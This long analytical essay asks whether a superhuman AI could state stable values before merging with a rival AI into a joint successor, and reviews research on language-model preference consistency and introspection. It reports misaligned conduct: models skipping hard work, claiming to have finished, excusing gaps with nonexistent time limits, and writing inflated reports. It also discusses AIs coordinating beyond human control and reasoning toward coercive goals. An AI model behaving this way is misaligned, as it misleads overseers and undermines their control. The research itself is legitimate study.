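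Merging AIs can tolerate more error than a philosophical definition can, because they only need a result that both prefer to war. But gwern's reply helps most when the advisor is roughly right about something, and it helps less if there are no settled values yet for the advisor to be right about.

### Choosing a way to reflect

Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, to show how far reflection might lead. Galaxy Joe wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, for reasons that ordinary Joe can't understand. Ordinary Joe feels drawn to a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that choosing it would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts that any fact settles whether galaxy Joe has found something precious or gone wrong.

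Reflecting only by learning everything relevant would be enough for Lonnie, but it can't settle a conflict between two things that an agent wants for their own sake. If Agent-4 loves both knowledge and approval, it could learn every relevant fact and still not know how much of one to give up for the other.

Agent-4 could instead use whichever method of reflection it currently prefers, if its drives agree on one. Carlsmith asks why preferences about how to reflect should have so much authority. A man might enjoy gossip and wish that he didn't. These two desires conflict, and the fact that the second is about the first doesn't prove that it should take priority.

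Agent-4 could also ask which method it would choose after reflecting. This test is circular, and nearly every method passes it. If someone brainwashed Agent-4 into maximising paperclips, it would afterwards believe the brainwashing had shown it what matters. In a milder example from Carlsmith, a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether to read it, and she will be glad of her choice either way.

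More checking doesn't remove the problem. Suppose Agent-4 decides that its values are whatever ten copies would agree on after a thousand years of thought. Carlsmith responds to rules like this by asking why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, since a longer process might catch mistakes that a shorter one missed. He concludes that people can't leave everything to their idealised selves and have to choose some of their values. AI 2027 describes Agent-4 as working out which of its preferences are its "real" goals, as though it were discovering them, but if Carlsmith is right, it would have to choose some of them.

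### How small differences could grow

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expect the outcome of an AI's reflection to depend heavily on the details of its starting point. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for their book on AI risk, they point out that when two of an AI's drives conflict, it has to use its other drives to settle the conflict, and that it will correct whatever it regards as a flaw at the time.

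*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* gives curiosity as an example. Once an AI can calculate how much a piece of information is worth, it no longer needs an impulse to seek information out. The AI may still keep the impulse if it is fond of it, or delete it if not. Two equally curious AIs could therefore become very different because of a small difference in how they feel about being curious. Each AI would then use its altered mind to decide what to alter next, so the difference could keep growing.

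Yudkowsky and Soares also know several people who trace their personal philosophy to a single thought they had at about the age of six. These people tend to feel that the thought wasn't inevitable, and that if something had prevented it on Tuesday, it might not have come on Thursday. This is fairly weak evidence, because they can't test what would have happened otherwise, and a child who missed the thought at six might have reached the same philosophy some other way at fifteen.

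Unlike people, Agent-4 could start a thousand copies of itself, give them the same books in different orders, and compare the values they reached. If all thousand reached the same values, this would resolve the concern. If they reached twelve different sets of values, its reflection would have no single answer, and Agent-4 still wouldn't know which set to give Consensus-1.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to eventually reach a state where its core preferences hardly change. Even so, copies of the same AI might settle on different values. A charter that refers to "the settled values of the stored copy of Agent-4" would then be incomplete, because it would also have to specify what the stored copy reads, in what order, and whom it talks to. If all of that were fixed, including the random numbers, a computer would produce the same answer every time. But the parents would have chosen that answer,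 perhaps without realising it, when they drew up the reading list.

### When drives disagree

The examples so far involve a single mind that may change as it reflects. *The self-unalignment problem* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) instead describes a mind with conflicting parts. In its simple model, the parts want different things but share a picture of the world, and some mechanism turns what they want into actions. "What the system wants" could then mean what the mechanism produces, what the individual parts want, or what a better mechanism would produce.

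Kulveit and Hadshar's examples, which concern AIs that serve people, show how much the choice matters. In one, a woman asks an AI to make her more productive at work. If it considers only her request, it might make her stop caring about her friends and family. In another, she asks it to book a holiday with her partner. If it considers only what her parts want, it might decide that she secretly wants to leave him, so it might book somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up. Consensus-1 could misread Agent-4 in either way.

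They also warn that the balance between a system's drives may shift as it becomes more intelligent. If two drives get the same amount of computing power, the one whose aims are easier to calculate may gain an advantage. Agent-4 can check whether it has satisfied its drive to write working code by running the code, but its drive towards knowledge is much vaguer. After a century of reflection, the coding drive might have more influence than it started with, just because it was easier to work out what would satisfy it.

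Even without any such shift, the result can depend on the order in which an AI considers its options. Suppose it has three equally strong drives and could use an asteroid belt for telescopes (X), data centres (Y) or particle colliders (Z).

| Drive | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

The AI compares two options at a time and keeps the one that most of its drives prefer. Drives 1 and 3 prefer X to Y, drives 1 and 2 prefer Y to Z, and drives 2 and 3 prefer Z to X. Each option therefore beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, and the order of comparison decides the winner:

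| First pair | Winner | Next comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | X against Z | Z |
| Y and Z | Y | Y against X | X |
| Z and X | Z | Z against Y | Y |

Two copies of the same AI, with the same drives and information, could settle on different uses for the belt because one of them happened to think about telescopes first. Thinking for longer wouldn't help, because whichever option wins, two of the three drives prefer one of the rejected options. An AI that kept reopening the question would cycle through the options forever.

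This is a version of a paradox about elections that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. A real network's drives probably don't hold majority votes, and if the AI knew how strongly each drive favoured each option, it could break the circle. Suppose the drives score the options like this:

| Drive | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
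| Total | 16 | 19 | 11 |

Now Y wins, whatever the order. But the drives' scores, like the skating judges' marks, have no common unit. If drive 3's scores should be twice as high, the totals become 22, 19 and 21, and X wins. An AI with several drives therefore has to solve the same problem of scale as two AIs that are merging.

### What choices can't reveal

Agent-4 can't avoid such puzzles by studying its billions of past choices alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that an agent's choices don't reveal what it wants unless one already knows something about how well it pursues its goals.

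They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. If π stands for everything the agent would do in every situation, then:

p(R) = π

An observer sees π and wants to know R. But for any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two. In particular, every planner p has an opposite, −p, which treats each reward function the way p would treat its negative. Two reversals cancel out, so:

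−p(−R) = p(R) = π

If p is a perfect planner, the right-hand description is of a rational agent that wants R, and the left-hand description is of a perfectly irrational agent that wants the opposite. Both behave in exactly the same way. Suppose a man orders coffee every morning and never tea. He may like coffee and be good at getting what he likes, he may hate coffee and always choose what he hates, or he may want nothing at all and just order coffee.

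Watching him for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who can already predict everything the agent will do. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit the same data, doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, "perfectly irrational and wants the opposite" is hardly more complicated than "rational and wants R", since it adds only two minus signs.

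The simplest explanations also include some that nobody believes, such as that people want exactly what they do at every moment and never make mistakes. A sensible account has to specify which actions were mistakes, so it is longer. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that makes the sensible account shorter.

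This ambiguity matters for an AI that sets out to satisfy someone's preferences, though a similar one in physics would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong's informal follow-up, describes a theory that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory, because the predictions are the same. But the AI will do opposite things depending on whether it thinks the person wants R or −R. A commenter gives a more realistic case. An AI might conclude that a woman doesn't really want the coffee she drinks every day, because she is only dependent on it. It might also conclude that she really wants the heroin she has never tried, because she would want it once she had tried it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing between such theories requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as a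 preference and what counts as a mistake.

Agent-4 can do better than an outside observer because it can look inside its own network. It could find the part that scores plans, as Gilg and colleagues did in Gemma, and see how the rest of the network uses the score. It could also check what happens when a plan fails. If the network looks for another way to reach the same end, that end is probably a goal. If it keeps repeating a behaviour that is no longer useful, it is more likely following a habit. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't rule out learning from this kind of evidence.

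But nothing in the network marks which parts are values and which are flaws. Suppose Agent-4 finds a circuit that halves the value of any result for each year it has to wait. A discovery worth 100 that takes five years then scores about 3, so Agent-4 passes it up for one worth 10 today. The circuit might represent a real preference for having things soon, or it might be a flaw in Agent-4's planning, in which case the successor should correct it and wait for the better discovery. Agent-4 could understand every connection in the circuit and still have to decide which description to accept.

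### Constructing an answer

If there is no answer to find, an AI might be able to construct one. Armstrong later proposed a way to do this for humans. He starts with the many small judgements people make in their minds, such as that one outcome is better than another or that some action was foolish. He also includes judgements about simple imaginary situations, such as whether a man would have wanted sushi if he had passed the sushi restaurant. He leaves out anything people would endorse only in extreme conditions, because drugs or brain surgery could make them endorse almost anything.

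These judgements often conflict. For example, many people want to be both generous and rich. Armstrong's basic method weights each preference by how strongly the person holds it, then adds the weighted preferences into a single utility function. For preferences about what kind of person to be, he suggests a "smooth minimum", which stays close to the lowest score. This makes it hard to raise the total by sacrificing one part of a person's identity to another. People's preferences about their own preferences also count, and strong ones can change the method itself.

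Which plan an AI prefers can depend on how its drives are combined. Suppose Agent-4 cares equally about satisfying its curiosity and being loyal to its collective. One plan scores 10 for curiosity and 0 for loyalty, while another scores 4 for each. The first plan wins by 10 to 8 if the scores are added, but the second wins by 4 to 0 if each plan is judged by its lower score.

Armstrong admits some of his choices are arbitrary. He aims for an adequate result because he doesn't think an optimal one exists. He still wants a utility function because he expects events to push most agents towards having one eventually, and he would rather start with an adequate one than hope that random drift leads somewhere good.

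Agent-4 could apply a similar method to its drives and bring the result to the negotiations, where it could be included in Dai's weighted average. But Agent-4 would have had to choose how to combine its drives without a complete set of values to guide the choice. It might be content with that, as a couple can be happy with a name they picked for their child from a shortlist.

### Living with more than one answer

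The best reply to this view may be that an agent doesn't need a unique answer. In a comment on Kulveit and Hadshar's essay, Charlie Steiner writes that reflection has many possible stopping points, and that it now seems "wild to expect otherwise." He argues that any process said to have only one must be biasing the result somewhere. He thinks many stopping points are good, and that people can reach one of them through a process they trust by their own standards.

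Kulveit answered that he mainly worried about setting up a process without understanding it. He would expect reasonable results from people who deliberated in a sealed box for thousands of years, but he wouldn't trust a series of language models to deliberate for that long while deciding how to train their own successors. Agent-4's situation looks more like that of the language models, although Agent-4 would understand its successors much better than anyone understands language models today.

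Carlsmith also sees some merit in tolerance. His possible idealised selves might disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks. A successor could treat Agent-4's possible endpoints the same way, avoiding anything nearly all of them would rule out and allowing itself more freedom elsewhere.

A range of acceptable answers could even make a merger easier. Suppose Agent-4 would be content with any of the three uses for the asteroid belt, and DeepCent-2 wants most of the belt's metal. If telescopes need much less metal than colliders or data centres, the two AIs can agree on telescopes, and Agent-4 gives up nothing it cares about. This works best before Agent-4 has finished reflecting, because a copy that had already settled on colliders would see telescopes as a loss, even if it might easily have settled on telescopes instead.

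Reflection might also converge in practice, with many different routes leading to nearly the same values. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but gives no evidence for it, and the example of the three drives shows that it isn't guaranteed. For Agent-4, convergence is most likely on things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as energy and computing power. Its possible selves could then agree on what to do for a long time, perhaps for as long as Consensus-1 was still expanding, even though they would disagree about what those resources were for.

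Even if reflection doesn't converge, an agent with firm convictions has reason to prefer some endpoints to others, so it takes a risk by assuming convergence. If Agent-4 is certain that it loves research and has doubts only about approval, open-ended reflection could make it lose its love of research. It would be better off with a more cautious process that settled its doubts about approval and left that love alone.

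People also make binding commitments long before their values have settled. They marry at twenty-five, take religious vows and have children, and we don't usually expect them to finish reflecting on their values first. The commitment often shapes what they come to value. A man who wasn't sure he wanted to be a father may find, ten years later, that little else matters as much to him. Agent-4 could treat the merger the same way, by deciding what to stand for, signing the agreement, and letting that commitment shape what it values afterward.

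But human commitments usually have limits. Couples can divorce, priests can leave the Church, and even devoted parents keep some money and time for themselves. A full merger commits all of both parties' resources at once. If Agent-4 later regretted merging, it might have no resources left to choose differently.

### When stated values go out of date

An AI's account of its values could also be accurate when it signs an agreement but wrong soon afterwards. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, has argued that an AI built from a language model may reason its way to new goals once it can work on long tasks. To work efficiently, such an AI has to keep working out what each step is for. If it is sorting product reviews, it can reason that it is doing so to judge the product, and judging the product because a user asked it to. The same habit might lead it to consider why it does what users ask.

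Herd thinks the conclusions would be very hard to predict. An AI trained to be helpful and harmless might decide that harmlessness matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. It might also imagine situations its training never covered, such as running the world, and find that its goals imply something quite different there.

An AI with several goals has a reason to protect the most important ones from later changes, and Herd suggests that this could quite suddenly turn flexible goals into fixed ones. But the AI would first want to be sure which goals were most important, and trying to work that out could change them. All of this is still largely a prediction, and as of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments that directly tested what happens when a model reasons about its goals.

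The timing of a merger could matter a great deal. If Agent-4's goals settle before it signs, its statement of them should remain accurate, even if it locked in only the goals it happened to notice first. If it signs earlier, the successor may inherit values that Agent-4 would soon have abandoned.

In the earlier example of a merger that goes well, A gave three projects weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the successor divided the resources 50, 30 and 20 percent. Suppose that A, on reflection, comes to care less about project 1, and its new weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With the same bargaining weights as before, the successor should now divide the resources 18, 30 and 52 percent. B would welcome this change because project 3 is its favourite. If A had instead come to care even more about project 1, B would have insisted on the original agreement. As with the rest of the charter, the two AIs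 would find it easiest to agree on a rule for revisions before they know which of them it will favour.

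## Whether trained models have preferences consistent enough to state

All four views on the merger assume something about how consistent an AI's preferences are. If Agent-4 gives much the same answer however and whenever someone asks what it wants, it has definite preferences to bring to the negotiations. If its answers change with the wording or the task, even an honest report may be true only at the moment Agent-4 makes it. Researchers can't question Agent-4, but they have questioned many of today's language models.

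### Two ways of having several goals

In his supplement on AI goals, Kokotajlo describes two ways an AI might combine the goals it picks up in training. In a weighted compromise, it trades the goals off against each other in every situation. For example, a woman who cares about her own life and other people's might give away 10 percent of her income and spend some weekends working out where to send it. In an if-else compromise, the AI pursues one goal in some situations and another in the rest. Kokotajlo's example is a company that maximises profit but whose staff would switch to relief work if a disaster struck nearby. The company doesn't donate to distant disasters or prepare for the next local one, which it would do if it valued profit and disaster relief in some fixed proportion.

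Even tiny networks can learn if-else goals. Kokotajlo cites one that learned to find virtual cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past it towards the corner. It had learned to head for the corner, and to look for cheese only once it got there.

Kokotajlo gives an 80 percent chance that if-else compromises will feature prominently in a system at the level of Agent-3, and a 40 percent chance that weighted compromises will. Larsen gives 90 percent for each, and Lifland gives 80 percent for each.

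The difference matters a great deal for a joint successor. Suppose an AI cares about knowledge and approval, and its successor has to choose between two designs for a fleet of space probes. Design X scores 10 for knowledge and 2 for approval, while design Y scores 4 and 9. If the AI compromises by weighting knowledge at 70 percent and approval at 30 percent, X gets 7.6 and Y gets 5.5, so the successor builds X. A modest error in the weights does no harm here, because with 60 and 40 percent X still scores higher, at 6.8 to 6.

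Now suppose the AI has an if-else compromise. It wants only knowledge while it is doing research, and only approval while an evaluator is grading its work. X is better for knowledge and Y is better for approval, so the successor needs to know which situation it is in. Designing the probes is research, but both parents will also judge the design, and the AI never encountered that combination in training. Even if it described both goals perfectly, the successor wouldn't know which one applied. Counting how often each goal was active wouldn't help, because an AI's spending 70 percent of its time on research reflects the work its developers gave it and is little evidence of how much it values knowledge.

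An AI with if-else goals, which pursues different goals in different contexts, has a reason to combine them before a merger. Kokotajlo imagines someone who volunteers with activists and also works at a company, and who serves each group's aims only while among its members. This person may never think to ask the activists about an advertising campaign, even though that would be an easy way to help the company. In a footnote, Kokotajlo notes that such an agent can often gain by changing itself to pursue a weighted mix of its goals. But it would have to choose the weights, and its past behaviour may not imply any.

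### Turning choices into a utility function

The best-known evidence that models have orderly preferences comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and made 23 language models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, which gave them a probability that a model would prefer one outcome to the other.

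They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome fluctuates from one question to the next. It has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures the size of the fluctuations. The probability that a language model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 percent and larger numbers into higher probabilities. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1 and a parrot has an average utility of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so it predicts that the language model will choose the kayak about 84 percent of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. If the fitted values also predict choices not used in the fitting, the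 language model's preferences have something like a single order.

The fit improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues also counted preference cycles, like the one among the three uses for the asteroid belt. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to the three comparisons are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 percent of triples. These models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When they answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

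Some of these preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny favouring any country if asked directly. Larger models also had utilities more similar to each other's, probably because their training data overlap. If that trend continued in much stronger systems, two merging AIs might have less to bargain over than AI 2027 suggests.

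Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version depended on superficial features of the question. They translated the question into other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and put the question after long passages about software faults. The utilities hardly changed. Even leading models sometimes chose "A" or "B" regardless of what it stood for, but they argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When Mazeika and colleagues counted such answers as 50–50, the fitted utilities predicted other choices much better.

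### What a forced choice leaves out

Allowing only two answers to a question can also make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined the ranking of lives by country using rating scales. Scores were fairly uniform across countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but a hierarchy reappeared on a four-point scale without one.

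*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked the values of 24 models in two ways. The first ranking came from asking each model which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. The second came from what the model chose to do in dilemmas where the values conflicted, so it shows the model's revealed preferences, the ones an observer infers from its choices. When the models had to decide every time, the two rankings often differed. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between them was only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order.

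Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when they compared values in the abstract. Every model gave one of these answers in at least 48 percent of comparisons. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, apparently because the forced answers had mixed firm preferences with arbitrary ones. But when the dilemmas also allowed these answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

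That last result is less bad for the merger than it sounds. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so some models had few firm choices left to compare. For an AI with if-else goals, "depends" is also the accurate answer. A negotiating partner would have to ask what it depends on, which a ranking of values can't show.

### How much the task matters

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested that dependence directly in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They repeated part of the *Utility Engineering* experiment on five models with 50 outcomes. They sometimes asked for a choice on its own and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

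The broad order of preferences stayed much the same across contexts. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96, partly because almost any model puts saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt. Rankings changed much more within these broad categories. On average, 60.8 percent of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least two of the contexts. Outcomes involving human lives and the AI's own survival were among the less stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no writing task.

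A successor would also need to know how much of one thing is worth giving up for another, and these exchange rates were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. In the earlier example of a merger that goes well, project 1 received half of the resources. If A's answers in another context made that project worth 2.47 times as much relative to the others, its share would rise to about 65 percent, even though A's network was the same.

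Some of these shifts may have little to do with the model's own preferences. A model writing a Reddit post may choose whatever it thinks the user wants the post to argue, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences. Agent-4 would have to make that distinction before it could say which of its answers were its own. It also couldn't just trust the answers it gives when it has no other task, because asking without a task produced one of the more unusual sets of rankings in the experiment.

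A model's preferences can also depend on which options are listed and in what order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' investment choices were almost free of cycles, but moving an option within the list could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third asset that was plainly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly the model preferred one of those two over the other.

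### One ranking or several

Fitting a utility function assumes that a model has one ranking and departs from it at random. If so, a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C at least as reliably as it makes either of the other choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that seven models broke this rule too often for chance to explain. In one test, models chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to hit the old woman rather than the athlete. Such inconsistencies remained when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

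Chawla and colleagues then tried a different statistical model, in which a language model has several consistent rankings and draws one of them for each choice. This often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The results also show that a language model can be consistent about one subject and not about another. On the car dilemmas, the open model Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking, while the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two. When judging which of two jokes was funnier, the newer model needed about three rankings and the older model needed one.

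This resembles an if-else compromise in which chance, rather than the situation, selects the goal. It would be easier to include in a merger, because an AI with two rankings could report both and how often it uses each, and the successor could treat them as two parties with their own bargaining weights.

Several rankings don't always mean several sets of values, though. Some models' comparisons of the populations of American cities also didn't fit a single ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, presumably because it was confused about the city. An AI that found several rankings in its own choices would have to work out which came from mistakes like this.

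### From choosing to acting

A model that chooses between two sentences doesn't have to act on its choice, so its answers may not show what it would do when something was at stake. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with their choices in more detailed scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that those choices were still hypothetical, so they had 20 models carry out the tasks that the models chose. The models were more likely to pick the shorter version of a job when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Several models had a large bias towards one position on the list, but after Wang and colleagues corrected for this, the more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.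 This is good support for the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported.

Carrying out a chosen task is different from working towards a preferred outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices held back for testing. They then entered the models in imaginary competitions for the best essay, grant abstract, translation or report on a technical failure. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model sometimes ranked high and sometimes low.

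A panel of AI judges compared the entries without knowing which was which. They preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is about chance. The models could do better. When Zhou and Ackerman stressed the importance of good work, their entries won 76.8 percent of the time.

The models' work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so they did not simply ignore the prize, as they might have if they didn't believe in the sponsor. The experiment suggests that a utility function can describe a model's answers very well without describing anything the model will make an effort to bring about. If two AIs merged based on such answers, their successor might pursue outcomes that neither of them would have worked for.

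### Systematic and random mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AIs go wrong by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose one clock is always ten minutes slow, and another is equally likely to be ten minutes slow or ten minutes fast. Both have an average squared error of 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first clock, whose error is all bias, and 1 for the second, whose error is all variance.

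Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors. This is partly because models think longer about harder questions. But even on the same question, the longer half of a model's attempts had a much larger random share of errors than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share for most of them.

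Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

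These results concern mistakes and are weaker evidence about values. A model that gives a different wrong answer to a physics question every time may still have a very stable preference for approval. The models tested also date from 2025 and are much weaker than current ones. Hägele and colleagues add that their tasks had well-specified targets. They worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, consistent pursuit of it would come to dominate as models improve. In AI 2027, Agent-4 gets its drives from this kind of training.

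Random variation is also the easiest kind of inconsistency for Agent-4 to remove. Averaging several independent answers divides the variance by the number of answers, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini. If 80 points of an error of 100 come from variance, averaging 16 answers cuts the total error to 25. Averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't take back its actions, but Agent-4 could poll thousands of its copies before it signed anything. Polling would do little about if-else goals, because copies in the same situation would all follow the same goal, and averaging the answers of copies in different situations might produce a policy that none of them would follow.

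### A kludge that did well in training

In an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes behaviour that is too regular to be noise but doesn't seem to come from a single goal. He draws mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long projects that were hard to check. The models would skip the harder parts of a job, claim to have finished, and write reports that made the work look better than it was.

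Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks poor grading during training is the main cause, since a grader who can't easily check a piece of work will reward it for looking good. He attributes much of the behaviour to the "kludge of motivations" mentioned earlier, along with some motivated reasoning, and doesn't believe it is deliberate sabotage.

Several details of the models' behavior look like an if-else compromise. When an AI reviewer pointed out that something was missing, the models often made excuses, such as a nonexistent time limit. They were much more responsive when a human user only hinted at the problem. If someone asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. Nobody could predict these differences from a statement that the models give 60 percent weight to finishing the job and 40 percent to seeming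 to have finished it.

These are one researcher's impressions, and he points out that his unusual uses of the models make such problems more common. He gave a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45 percent chance that it would all but disappear. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist in work that even human experts can't agree how to judge. Working out one's own values is work of this kind. An AI with a drive to appear successful might skip the difficult parts, produce a polished account of its values, and sincerely believe it.

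Greenblatt also explains how such a kludge could become more unified. If training rewarded apparent success over longer and longer periods, a model might come to pursue apparent success as a broad, long-run goal. This goal would be simpler to report, but it would make the model more dangerous.

### What to expect from stronger AIs

Within one type of question, consistency fairly clearly rises with capability. More capable models have fewer preference cycles, both when they compare descriptions and when they have to do the work. Across situations, more capable models may be less consistent. In the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small model Llama 3.1 8B the least. The median exchange rate varied by a factor of 3.68 in Claude and 1.69 in Llama.

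Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the two findings are compatible. A more capable model may notice more about its situation and respond to it more consistently. An AI with if-else goals would show the same pattern, with preferences that are consistent within each situation but differ between situations.

A superintelligence would have strong reasons to reconcile its conflicting goals. Doing so could let it gain from trade between them, as Kokotajlo suggests, and would make it easier to merge with. It would be far better than any current model at finding its inconsistencies. Today's context effects therefore don't establish a limit on Agent-4, though Agent-4 would still have to decide which goal wins each conflict.

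There is less evidence about long-run goals, because nearly all of these experiments use short questions or tasks. But Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more gently as the delay grows. Larger models tended to fit this curve better than smaller ones.

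An agent that discounts in this way changes its mind as time passes. Suppose it divides the value of any result by one plus the number of years until the result arrives. It would take a discovery worth 10 today over one worth 15 next year, because the second is worth only 7.5 to it now. If the same choice lies five years ahead, the two are worth 10/6 and 15/7, or about 1.7 and 2.1, so it would rather wait for the better discovery. Five years later, it will prefer the earlier one. Its answers at either time fit a utility function, but a successor built from the answers it gave five years in advance would keep waiting for better discoveries when the original agent would by then choose earlier ones.

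## Whether models can report the preferences training gave them

The four views on the merger also differ on whether an AI can say what it wants. An AI can choose very consistently and still describe its choices wrongly. A wine buyer might insist that he chooses by region, while his receipts show that he nearly always buys the second-cheapest bottle. If Agent-4 understood its own preferences no better than that, it could be honest with DeepCent-2 and still ask for a successor that didn't share them.

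Such errors would most weaken the optimistic view, in which each side brings a known set of goals to the negotiations. They could also spoil a deferred merger or a treaty.

### Faithful and grounded reports

A self-report is what a system says its preferences are when asked. It is faithful if it matches the system's revealed preferences. It is grounded if the same internal process that produces the choices also causes the report. A man who knows he snores only because his wife told him can give a faithful report that isn't grounded. If he stopped snoring, he would keep saying he snored until she told him otherwise.

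Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use the word "introspection" only for reports that are faithful and grounded. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, similarly require that a report accurately describe an internal state and be causally linked to it. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and explain its creative process. Gemini's explanation included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no way of doing. They concluded that the explanation was most likely an imitation of how people talk about writing.

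Imitation is hard to rule out when a model describes ordinary preferences. A model that claims to like natural light in a flat may only be repeating what most people like. To test whether models know their own preferences, researchers therefore need to ask about preferences that a model couldn't have guessed or read about.

### Planting preferences at random

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used examples of choices to train models to seek or avoid risk. The models could then describe this tendency with some accuracy, although nothing in the training data had described it. But a merger requires knowing how much risk one would accept for how much gain, which is much more specific than knowing that one likes risk.

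Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested for it by planting preferences with exact numbers. They invented 100 tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, or its smaller version GPT-4o-mini, had to choose on behalf of a character. Macbeth was looking for a flat, for example, and Thor for a refrigerator. The options in each task differed in five attributes, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height. For every character, a computer drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. The character preferred whichever option had the higher score:

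score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

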